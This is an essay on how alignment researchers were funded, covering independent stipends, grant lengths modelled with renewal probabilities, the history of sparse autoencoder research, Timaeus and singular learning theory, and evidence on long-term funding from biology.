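The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn. The recommendations matter more than usual to both researchers because the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported Wentworth since 2019 and Kosoy since at least 2020, has closed.

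### Two years from two funders, or one award at a time

The Long-Term Future Fund supported Kosoy for two years and Wentworth for one, although it understood Kosoy's work less well. Cost may be part of the reason, since someone else was paying half of Kosoy's salary, which would make a longer commitment easier. The fund's half came to $100,000 over two years, while Wentworth's full pay for one year was $180,000.

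Sharing a stipend also makes a refusal less damaging. Suppose every funder has an 80% chance of renewing, and each decides independently:

| Arrangement | Full pay | Half pay | No pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder pays everything | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Two funders pay half each | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Expected pay is the same in both cases, but the researcher with two funders is much less likely to lose everything. Half of Kosoy's stipend was $4,167 a month, which might be enough for her to keep working while she looked for another funder. The advantage disappears if each funder will pay only when the other does. She would then have a 64% chance of full pay and a 36% chance of nothing, which is worse than having one funder. Two funders may also run short of money in the same year, as many did after FTX collapsed.

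The two-year term also helped Kosoy because, if her stipend started soon after the April 2023 decision, she didn't need to renew it during the fund's shortage that summer. Wentworth's one-year stipend was due to end around September 2023, when, according to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's bar was at its highest. He did get another year, and his $200,000 was about 40% of what the fund gave out in an average month during that period. Someone with weaker support and the same dates might have had to stop.

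Wentworth benefited from reapplying. His monthly rate doubled between late 2021 and January 2024, and each new award let him describe his research differently, first as testing the hypothesis, then as open-ended work, and then as applications of natural abstraction. Kosoy's stipend fixed her pay for two years, but the fund described the stipend's purpose so broadly that she could probably change direction within the agenda.

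The shared two-year stipend looks better than shorter awards for most theorists. Wentworth did well with shorter awards because his reputation was growing and several managers already admired him, but a researcher can't count on either. The grant reports record the managers' opinions of him but not his view of being paid this way.

### Who else joined

A personal stipend doesn't pay for a second researcher, so the Long-Term Future Fund paid Wentworth's apprentice separately. In late 2021 it gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 to spend nine months learning from Wentworth how to solve problems that nobody yet understands. Habryka had little information about Eziz, but he considered Wentworth's research some of the most promising in alignment and wanted more people to work with him.

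Wentworth was also one of the first seven mentors at MATS. In September 2022 the fund gave David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi $26,342 for six months of work on modularity, the way a system divides into separate parts. They treated this as part of a larger question from Wentworth's research about what kinds of structure training and evolution tend to produce.

Fewer people seem to have tried to enter Kosoy's field. In July 2022 the fund gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before she started the MATS training programme. New scholars often need preparation, but this grant paid for learning one particular theory.

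The difficulty of the material explains this difference better than the type of grant does. Kosoy and Wentworth both had personal stipends, and the fund paid newcomers separately in both fields. But Habryka, who had assessed alignment research for years, could not get a simple account of Kosoy's agenda, whereas Hubinger could say in a few sentences what Wentworth wanted to test and why it mattered. A newcomer can also start on natural abstraction with a small experiment, but needs a lot of mathematics before contributing to Kosoy's theory. A comparison of two people can't rule out other causes, such as how much each of them enjoys mentoring.

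In its 2021 report, the Long-Term Future Fund warned that independent research often gets less attention than equally good work from an organisation, whose contacts share it. The fund advised a researcher on her third grant to publish more unfinished work so that others could find it and comment. That would probably help Kosoy less than most researchers, because readers who can't follow her finished mathematics are unlikely to find a draft easier.

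By 2025, however, both agendas had two established researchers. Kosoy had Appel, and Wentworth had David Lorell, who has co-written mathematical work on natural abstraction with him. If either lead researcher left, someone else would know the work well enough to continue it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $230,000 for Lorell that year, bringing the total for him and Wentworth to $488,000, compared with $140,000 for CORAL. CORAL had other funders, so Kosoy and Appel were not necessarily paid less. All three awards drew on both the main panel and the separate freedom panel, so each had at least two supporters.

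So Wentworth had more students but did not end up with a larger permanent team. Eziz doesn't appear again in the fund's grants through March 2023, although another funder or an anonymous grant may have paid for more time. Nine months may be long enough to learn how someone thinks about a problem, but a student needs their own salary to keep working on it, which Lorell had by 2025.

Kosoy had difficulty hiring a third researcher partly because few people have the mathematical skills she needs, and those who do can probably find work elsewhere. She also can't offer one of them a job until she has a year's salary, and donors may be reluctant to provide it before they know whom she would hire.

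## Sparse autoencoders and singular learning theory: work that others took over

Kosoy has struggled to find a third researcher, but two other lines of research with the same funders attracted plenty of people. Independent researchers helped to show that sparse autoencoders can make a language model's internal activity easier to read, and larger teams then developed the method much further. Singular learning theory, which is also highly mathematical, got its own research organisation, Timaeus.

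### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model's activations are long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

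A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that tries to undo this. It learns a dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In an example from *Explaining Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a model says "prince" because its activations are 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young. Nobody chooses these features in advance. Training looks for the dictionary that minimises:

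Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

Here x is the real activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and α sets the penalty for using features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C reproduce x exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for C alone. If C is active mainly on legal terms, a researcher can label it "legal terms", which would have been hard to work out from two neurons that each also respond to other things.

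### From a company to independent researchers

This line of work started at a company, Conjecture. *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, tested the method on artificial data whose correct features were known. The method worked on that data but struggled on real models. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the researchers said they had not had much time for the project since.

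Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith, who both received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, repeated the experiments on artificial data. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they published code for others to test and extend, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Smith then tried the method on a real six-layer language model, and Cunningham checked whether the features were easier to interpret than neurons. Robert Huben did his own partial replication. The three wrote a paper with Aidan Ewart and Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research.

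It is hard to say how far the fund's grants caused this. Zhang and colleagues discuss Smith's work under the heading of a $40,000, six-month stipend to build language-model tools that would help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating content. That was probably an earlier grant, because they list his $40,000 from October 2023 as funding for sparse autoencoders. The fund therefore seems to have been paying Smith for other work when he took up the method. It gave him enough freedom to change his plans but didn't choose the new topic.

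The same list dates Cunningham's $35,923 and Ewart's $7,929 to October 2023, a month after the paper came out. Part of Cunningham's grant was for drafting the paper, so the date may be misleading, or he may have done the work before the money arrived. The paper's acknowledgements credit a different source of support for each of three researchers: the Long-Term Future Fund for Smith, an Open Philanthropy grant for Huben and the MATS programme for Cunningham. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied the computing through EleutherAI.

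### Two papers, a few weeks apart

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in September, and Anthropic's paper followed on 4 October. A member of the independent team compared the two in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The table combines that comparison with figures from the papers.

| | Independent team | Anthropic |
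|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | About two dozen |
| Language models | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | One small model with a single layer |
| Part studied | Mainly the residual stream, which carries information between layers | A layer of 512 neurons |
| Training data for the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) | 8 billion tokens |
| Features that never became active | Left alone | Reset during training |

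The independent team used a procedure from OpenAI to test whether a feature made sense. GPT-4 read passages in which the feature was active and described it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. One feature responded to the letter W and words starting with it, and scored 0.55. Another, supposedly about actions, scored −0.11, so its description was useless for predicting its activity. On average, the features scored much better than neurons or features found by standard statistical methods in the early layers, but hardly any better in the last one.

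The team also tested whether the features affected what the model did. If a sentence says that Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice hands a snack to someone, the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers replaced Bob with Vanessa in a second sentence and copied feature values from that sentence into the first. Shifting the model's answer took fewer changes with these features than with components from principal component analysis, a standard way to split data into parts. But the autoencoder's reconstructions lost a lot of information. Using them in place of the activations in one layer of the smaller model raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, from 25 to 40.

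Anthropic's evidence covered one small model but was more thorough. A team member scored random features and neurons by hand. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12, meaning he had a confident and specific explanation. The 4,096 features the team studied most closely preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

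### The dispute over credit

Zhang, who admitted he was no expert, thought both groups' work on sparse autoencoders was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft and strongly disagreed with his account. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method, and the independent paper did not. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing. When a reader asked about a conflict of interest, he replied that the critic didn't work at Anthropic.

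The critic was probably right that Anthropic's paper persuaded more people. Anthropic used 800 times as much data and checked its features in more ways. Neel Nanda replicated its main results on another one-layer model and released two trained autoencoders with a tutorial. But the independent team had used much larger language models, and Bricken and colleagues cited its results as a reason to hope that the method would scale. The independent team's paper also passed peer review and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

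Anthropic didn't take the idea from the grantees. Its paper described their project as a parallel investigation, and credited Sharkey and his colleagues at Conjecture for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still trying several approaches. The groups were in contact throughout. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had commented on Conjecture's report and replicated some of its experiments, and Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart all gave feedback on Anthropic's paper. A commenter on the comparison of the two papers called this multiple discovery, in which no single team was critical. That seems right. Without the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, Anthropic would probably have published much the same paper at about the same time, though with less reason to expect the method to work on larger models.

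The grants may have mattered more for the researchers' careers. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the fund's grantees who had worked on sparse autoencoders. It hired at least one of them, since a January 2025 update from its interpretability team lists Cunningham as an author. Adam Jermyn, who had received a small Open Philanthropy grant for independent research, was already a core contributor to the 2023 paper. According to Anthropic (2024), the team hired ten people in 2023 and had 17 by the following year, so it could offer permanent jobs to people whose stipends lasted six months.

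Success also made it harder for other independent researchers to get funding. By spring 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its bar for interpretability grants, partly because its own grantees had helped make the field less neglected. The fund called the change mild to moderate.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a member of the independent team wrote that the autoencoder was almost identical to what both groups had used eight months earlier. He liked some of the features but doubted that the method could find a specific feature researchers wanted. He also thought the features' names were misleading. The "Golden Gate Bridge feature" was clearly about the bridge only when it was very active, which he estimated was less than 10% of the time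 it was active.

Researchers still had no good way to measure success, because nobody knows the correct features of a real language model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposed comparing a sparse autoencoder's features, on specific tasks, with a dictionary built by people who already know the relevant concepts.

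By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). In one benchmark for controlling which language a model wrote in, a simpler method that adjusted the activations directly scored 84.5, while a method using sparse autoencoders scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap. The survey also cites evidence that models with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those of trained models. This makes automated scores like the ones in both 2023 papers weaker evidence. However, when Anthropic tried a model with shuffled weights, it could make little sense of the features, apart from many that responded to a single token.

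Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend simpler tools for researchers who already know what they want to detect or change. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful for exploring a model without a fixed target, or for investigating many questions with the same set of features. The independent team had hoped for a larger role in 2023, when it saw the method as a step towards a complete list of a model's features that could be used to rule out dangerous behaviour.

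Several people who worked on the method's problems had also started on small grants. In June 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Bart Bussmann $9,057 to spend two months testing whether alignment research suited him. He was later first author of papers in 2024 and 2025 on two improved designs. Noa Nabeshima, a co-author of the second paper, is probably the Nabeshima on Lightspeed's list of awards. Joseph Bloom, who had switched to sparse autoencoders partway through his Manifund grant, co-wrote a study of absorption. In absorption, a broad feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specialised feature already carries its information. For example, a feature for the word "short" might also carry the information that the word starts with S, so the feature for words starting with S does not activate.

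The method spread this widely partly because it took few resources to try. The independent team could train an autoencoder in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and anyone could download the code. As with steering vectors, newcomers could get a result before they had a long grant. Cunningham and Smith had also already carried on the work on sparse autoencoders after its first researchers, Conjecture's staff, turned to other projects.

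### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how models such as neural networks learn when many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In the model y = a × b × x, for instance, setting a to 0 makes the output 0 whatever b is. Standard statistical theory assumes this doesn't happen.

The theory scores a group of similar solutions, with lower scores being better. The score is approximately:

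F = n × L + λ × log n

The number of training examples is n, and L is the average error on each. The learning coefficient λ measures the solution's complexity. It is low when the parameters can vary a lot without changing what the model does. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.30 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.28 and λ = 40:

| Training examples | Score of simple solution | Score of complex solution |
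|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,585 | 1,741 |
| 50,000 | 15,108 | 14,433 |

The simple solution is better with 5,000 examples and the complex one with 50,000. The preferred solution switches abruptly at about 14,400 examples, a change researchers call a phase transition.

Developmental interpretability is the search for similar changes in a neural network during training. If a network forms new internal structures at identifiable moments, researchers might be able to study each one as it appears instead of untangling them all at the end. But the formula describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters, while real training adjusts one setting step by step, so only experiments can show whether real networks change in the same way.

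### How Timaeus got started

In late 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and the team that became Timaeus. Richardson says in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that the aim was to test whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing, rather than to produce major results. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Kosoy and Wentworth also endorsed the agenda, so it had support from theorists as well as from people who work on neural networks.

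Other funders paid for the same line of research at around that time:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | Hoogland's team |
| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed | $50,900 | Carroll, for developmental interpretability |
| October 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $40,000 for 6 months | Zachary Furman, in Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne |
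| March 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | $17,500 for 3 months | Garrett Baker |
| April 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 | Timaeus |
| After the Manifund grants | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $500,000 | Timaeus |

The three awards to Hoogland's team total $743,200, about a fifth of it from Manifund's regrantors. By April 2024 Timaeus had employees and contractors, and the Long-Term Future Fund's grant was to raise their pay. An individual stipend could not have supported these staff and contractors. Timaeus also gave researchers somewhere to work on the agenda when their own grants ended, and the agenda had a second base in Murfet's university group.

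Hoogland told Manifund that this was the team's first research funding and let them start months earlier. He was also "pretty sure" that the grants' public visibility helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. This is plausible, because Austin Chen remembered donors waiting for each other to go first on several projects, including Timaeus. But Hoogland was praising a funder in an article meant to attract donors to it, and Richardson, who worked for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway.

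The team's members had already run a conference on singular learning theory and alignment in 2023, and the first conference on developmental interpretability took place that November. The early grants therefore probably let Timaeus start several months sooner and made its finances more secure, but there is little sign that the agenda would have ended without them.

Timaeus and its collaborators have since published many papers, and its researchers have given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Richardson thought they had confirmed that phase transitions exist and matter, though he called his own understanding of the field shallow. Hoogland, who received the first grants, was still speaking for Timaeus when Richardson wrote his review in 2025. By then the agenda had more researchers and a budget, but they had not yet had to continue the work without Hoogland.

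## Did short terms and personal stipends limit what agendas could last?

Timaeus soon had employees, but most independent researchers had only a stipend with an end date. Critics of this arrangement think it made research agendas fragile. Their argument goes like this:

1. A researcher on short terms needs frequent renewals, and the money can stop at any of them.
2. A personal stipend pays one person, so nobody else gets paid to learn the work.
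3. The agenda therefore stops when its lead researcher runs out of money or leaves.

### How the risk of refusal adds up

Suppose each renewal succeeds with probability r, and an agenda ends at the first refusal. If the agenda needs T months and each grant lasts t months, the initial award pays for the first term and the researcher then needs T/t − 1 renewals. The chance of getting them all is:

r^(T/t − 1)

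For a four-year agenda, with r at 0.8:

| Arrangement | Renewals needed | Chance of lasting four years |
|---|---|---|
| One person, six-month terms | 7 | 21% |
| One person, one-year terms | 3 | 51% |
| One person, two-year terms | 1 | 80% |
| Two people with separate funding, one-year terms | 3 each | 76% that at least one continues |

In the last row, each person has a 49% chance of losing funding at some point, so the chance that both do is about 24%.

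An agenda is slightly more likely to last with one person on two-year terms than with two people on one-year terms, and it costs half as much. A funder worried only about refused renewals should therefore lengthen the terms before paying for a second person. But researchers also leave for other reasons. If each person also had a 15% chance of taking a job in any given year, the agenda would have a 42% chance of lasting with one person on two-year terms and a 46% chance with two people on one-year terms.

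An organisation can sustain an agenda longer than two separate stipends can because it can replace people. If a new colleague could take over immediately, a two-person agenda would end only if both people lost their funding at the same renewal. The chance of that is 4% at each renewal, so the agenda would have an 88% chance of lasting four years. That estimate is too optimistic for a subject like Vanessa Kosoy's, where a suitable replacement is hard to find and would need a long time to learn the theory.

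### Why renewals aren't equal or independent

In practice, some researchers have better chances than others, and a refusal from one funder may not be final. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Six-month terms | One-year terms | Two-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every renewal has an 80% chance | 21% | 51% | 80% |
| Half the researchers have a 95% chance each time, the other half 65% | 37% | 57% | 80% |
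| After a refusal, there is a 50% chance of replacing the money elsewhere | 48% | 73% | 90% |
| The risk of losing funding is 20% a year, however often the researcher applies | 46% | 51% | 64% |

The bottom row matters most for the argument against short terms. A funder may refuse a renewal because the research has gone badly or because donations have fallen, and both become more likely as time passes, regardless of how often the researcher has to reapply. If those were the only risks, a six-month renewal would succeed about 89% of the time, and six-month terms would be only slightly worse than one-year terms.

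So short terms do serious harm only if each application carries its own risk, which it often does. The application may go to a new evaluator who doesn't understand the work, and the researcher has only a few months of results to show. JJ Hepburn also heard from people who gave up because they couldn't face applying again. The true effect probably falls between the top and bottom rows, but nobody can say where without knowing how many renewals funders refused and why.

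The model also treats two people's chances as independent, although both may need money in the same bad year. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* describes such a year. For several years, alignment grantmakers had mostly complained of too few good projects, but within a month or two in 2023 they were short of money. This account relied mostly on word of mouth, but it fits the Long-Term Future Fund's decision to raise its bar for grants that July. Applying to several funders gave researchers only limited protection, because the funders shared some of their money.

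Suppose money is short in one year out of four, and each renewal has a 50% chance in those years and a 90% chance in the others. The average is still 80%, but the chance that at least one of two people on one-year terms lasts four years falls slightly, from 76% to 72%. If one funder makes a single decision about both people, the chance falls to 51%, because a refusal removes both.

Some researchers can also apply for academic grants, which virtual research institutes such as the Ronin Institute administer for people without a university post. This mainly helps those with a doctorate and publications, because academic funders tend to expect both.

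### Longer funding for biologists

The best outside evidence on long terms comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds biologists. It usually appoints them for five years and pays for whatever they choose to study. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared the institute's scientists with others who relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A typical NIH grant pays for a specific project and comes up for renewal after three to five years.

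Given the institute's refusal rates, 80% seems a reasonable guess for the chance of renewal in the model. The institute's first review ended the appointments of 15.5% of its scientists, and the second ended those of 28.3% of the rest. About 61% therefore passed both, which took around a decade because terms lasted five years. An independent researcher on six-month terms with an 80% chance at each renewal would have a similar chance, 64%, of passing two, but would face both within a year.

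A scientist who failed a review kept receiving money for two more years, and so had time to find other funding before closing the lab. A fund for independent researchers could offer a similar grace period fairly cheaply. If it refused 20% of renewals and paid each refused researcher for three more months, the average cost per renewal decision would be 0.6 months' pay, or 5% of a one-year stipend.

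The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. The institute's scientists already had better records, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who resembled those scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed. They dropped people without a good match, which left 69 scientists and 348 prize winners.

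The institute's support increased the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences by an estimated 97%. The scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. This suggests that they took more risks, rather than simply being better scientists all along.

The two groups' output was similar for the first three years and differed only after four or five. A funder who reviewed these scientists after six months, or even two years, would have seen no sign of the benefit.

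The study can't show how much of this came from longer terms, because the institute's scientists also had more money, more freedom and better feedback. They didn't publish more papers per dollar than the NIH's scientists. The selection panel may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do original work. Most importantly, these were successful scientists with university posts, typically leading groups of 10 to 25 people. If one of them left, others would know the work, so the study has little bearing on whether personal stipends leave an agenda without a successor.

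### Does a longer grant make people bolder?

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separated the effects of a grant's length from those of its size. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities and offered each a hypothetical grant with a random amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years. The professors chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list that included taking more risks and working faster.

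Professors were less likely to choose speed when grants were longer, but only those with tenure became more willing to take risks. Making a grant about 2.7 times as long had an effect on risk-taking that was roughly 10 percentage points larger for tenured professors than for the others. Realistic increases of 15–30% in a grant's size or length changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

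The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and only 3.3% of the people who received it completed it. Still, the result about tenure is a reason not to expect too much from extending a stipend from six months to a year. The researcher still has no job when the money ends, and may stick to safe questions because of that. Myers and Tham suggest other explanations for the result, such as the reputation that usually comes with tenure, or the fixed dates on which universities evaluate professors without it. Independent researchers have no tenure deadline, so they might respond to longer grants more than those professors did.

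Professors in the survey also said they would give up about $57,000 for each extra year of a grant, or 7% of the average amount on offer. This is weak evidence of how much researchers on stipends value longer grants, because professors mostly have a salary whatever happens to their grants. The average respondent earned about $157,000, of which only $25,000 depended on grants. For someone living on a stipend, stretching $60,000 from six months to twelve means living on $5,000 a month instead of $10,000.

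Longer stipends are therefore easier to justify as a way to keep researchers working than as a way to make them bolder. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), written by a committee of space physicists, does suggest that short funding cycles may push young scientists towards safe questions that are easy to evaluate. It also warns that one failed application can have lasting effects if competitions are rare and irregular. This is the committee's opinion of its own field, not a measurement, but the warning about failed applications also fits alignment researchers, who could apply to Lightspeed only once.

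### What happened to the early grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants worth $803,650 from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest. At least two years after each grant, he searched the web briefly for its results and compared them with what the grant was for.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
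|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants Sempere could judge, 11 did at least as well as expected. He described the success rate as 30–40%, but in his table the successful grants make up 48% of all the grants and 41% of the money. He first suspected that the grants with no visible results had failed, then learned that some of the recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

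People who had already done the kind of work they applied for did noticeably better. Sempere thought this fitted a pattern in which people work for free, show they can do the work, and later get paid. But that pattern favours people who can afford to work for free. He also found that individuals had done better than organisations, though he had few organisations to compare them with.

These results are a good reason to keep funding individuals, but they don't show whether anyone could sustain an agenda. A researcher who finished a project and then left the field would count as a success. Sempere kept most of his evaluations private to avoid hurting the grantees. The two he published covered Robert Miles's videos and a community centre in Moscow, neither of which was a research project.

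Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks independent researchers why they stopped. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers, but doesn't cover their grants. A survey of former grantees could ask when their money ended and what they did next.

In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a researcher explains that he had nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, between January 2019 and January 2020. He then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by the EA Foundation, and both rejected him. He needed about $5,000 a month, knew of no other promising funder and couldn't find an alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

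He left when the money ran out, but we don't know why the two funds turned him down. He noted that any job depends on getting results and building relationships. A longer first grant might have given him time for both, or it might have only delayed the same refusals.

### Skills that take longer than a grant

One independent researcher with a year or two of funding thought a first grant was quite easy to get, but staying funded was harder because the field had no long-term plan for people outside the big laboratories. Winning a new grant every year for ten years might be possible, but it would be very stressful. In the simple model, the chance of winning all nine renewals would be 13% if each had an 80% chance of success, and 39% if each had a 90% chance.

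The researcher also thought project grants were a bad fit for work that needs rare skills. Someone who leaves a career for a one-year project, expecting to return afterward, may first need a year of study to do the project well, and after two years away they may not be able to go back. If few other projects use those skills, that person has given up a lot for one year of useful work.

This applies more to some agendas than to others. A physicist who spends a year learning to train and examine neural networks can use those skills at many companies even if the alignment project fails, but a mathematician who spends the year on a theory with two active researchers has far fewer job options. Kosoy's two-year stipend was a sensible response to this problem. A newcomer to her field would have taken a much bigger risk on a six-month grant.

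A researcher at FAR AI said that failed independent research also looks worse to employers than a mediocre doctorate, because the student at least has the degree. The same researcher doubted that many people could become senior researchers without supervision, so paying beginners for longer might not produce people who could lead an agenda. Another commenter expected the best beginners to be ready to lead a team after a year or two of research, which is still much longer than a six-month grant.

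### Other reasons agendas stopped

An agenda that stops soon after a grant ends may have stopped for another reason, most obviously higher pay at a company. A researcher who could earn several times the stipend there might leave even with three years of guaranteed funding.

If researchers leave because their grants end, departures should cluster around the end dates. If companies attract them, many should leave partway through a grant, as Alexander Turner seems to have done. Timing would not fully separate these explanations, though, because uncertainty about renewal may lead a person with four months of pay left to start looking for a job.

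Companies also offer researchers things that money alone can't buy. OpenAI has acknowledged that independent researchers often have difficulty doing work that requires the most advanced models and a lot of computing. It has an interest in presenting its own laboratory as the place for such work, but it wrote this while announcing a donation to outside alignment research. Access to models and computing is a much weaker attraction for researchers in mathematical theory, who need neither.

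Some agendas may also have ended because their results were weak. In Sempere's review, six of the 17 grants he could judge fell short of expectations, which suggests that weak results are common. If the same is true of alignment projects in general, funders should have let many of them end. But a theory that needs three years of work can look weak after six months, so short terms may still explain some of these endings.

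Other people leave because they want colleagues. One researcher who had given up income and career prospects to work on alignment full-time expected to be much more effective in a group. Paying people separately contributes to their loneliness, so a grant for two people might have solved this researcher's problem, but a longer personal stipend would not have.

Many applicants never intended to start an agenda. Suppose a fund gives 100 people six-month grants, and 60 of them only want time to change careers. If the other 40 apply for a renewal and 80% succeed, the fund renews 32 grants. Someone who saw only the list of grants might conclude that renewals were hard to get, even though most people who applied for one succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund's lists mix these groups, so a low share of repeat grants is weak evidence of how the fund treated people who wanted to continue.

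Some funders intended their grants as trials. Oliver Habryka once compared the Long-Term Future Fund's role to venture funding, with other funders taking over once a project was established. He pointed out that supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have used almost all of the fund's budget at the time. He also admitted that the process involved a lot of unnecessary uncertainty, and tried to predict which projects other funders would support.

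This explains why the terms were short, but they could still have made agendas fragile. A trial works only if someone funds the next stage. Organisations could find such a funder. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. An individual with a five-year plan had no regular programme to apply to.

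### In defence of short grants

A fund that makes short grants can try more people and stop paying for weak work sooner. Suppose a fund has $1.2 million, each researcher costs $10,000 a month, and one applicant in five is strong, but the fund can't tell which ones in advance. It could pay five people for two years each, and on average one of them would be strong.

Or it could pay 12 people for six months each, which costs $720,000. On average 2.4 of them would be strong. If six months were enough to identify the strong ones, the fund could pay them for another 18 months and have about $48,000 left. It would get more than twice as many strong researchers working for two years. The others would have lost six months each, instead of two years.

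This is a powerful argument, especially for experiments that give results quickly, but it depends on the fund being able to judge the work after six months. Suppose the results by then don't show who is strong, and the fund chooses at random whom to keep paying. It can afford to keep 2.7 of the 12 on average, of whom only about 0.5 will be strong. That is half as many as if it had funded five people for two years from the start. The trial therefore makes things worse for agendas that need two years to produce anything.

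The biologist Mario Capecchi's work shows that a good idea can look bad for years. In 1980, NIH reviewers funded his application but told him to drop one of its three projects, a way of altering specific genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the money on it anyway. He had strong evidence within four years, the NIH renewed his grant enthusiastically, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel Prize for this work. Capecchi thought his funding would have ended abruptly if the evidence had come too late. We rarely hear about scientists who ignored the same advice and failed, so his case doesn't prove that reviewers should approve everything. But even a good reviewer could have learned little from his first six months of work.

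Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists who did the Howard Hughes study, also modelled how a funder should pay someone to explore new ideas. He found that the funder should tolerate early failure and reward later success. If researchers know that one bad review will end their pay, they will choose work that looks good at the review. A funder can therefore benefit from promising in advance to keep funding someone, even if stopping would later seem the better use of the money. Keeping that promise sometimes means paying for another year of work the funder no longer believes in.

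The Howard Hughes Medical Institute seems to have been lenient at a scientist's first review, since publications predicted the result of the second review but not the first. The Long-Term Future Fund did roughly the opposite, setting a higher bar for the first renewal than for the original grant. This made sense for people it knew little about, whereas the institute had chosen scientists with long records.

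Funders could use these approaches in sequence. A newcomer could get six months, and someone who used them well could then get two years, with a few months' pay if the funder decided to stop funding them. Zhang objects that people spend very short instalments looking for jobs, but that would then apply only to the first grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's records show only limited movement in this direction. Of the seven alignment researchers who had comparable grants in both of its payout reports, three got a longer term the second time, but none got more than a year.
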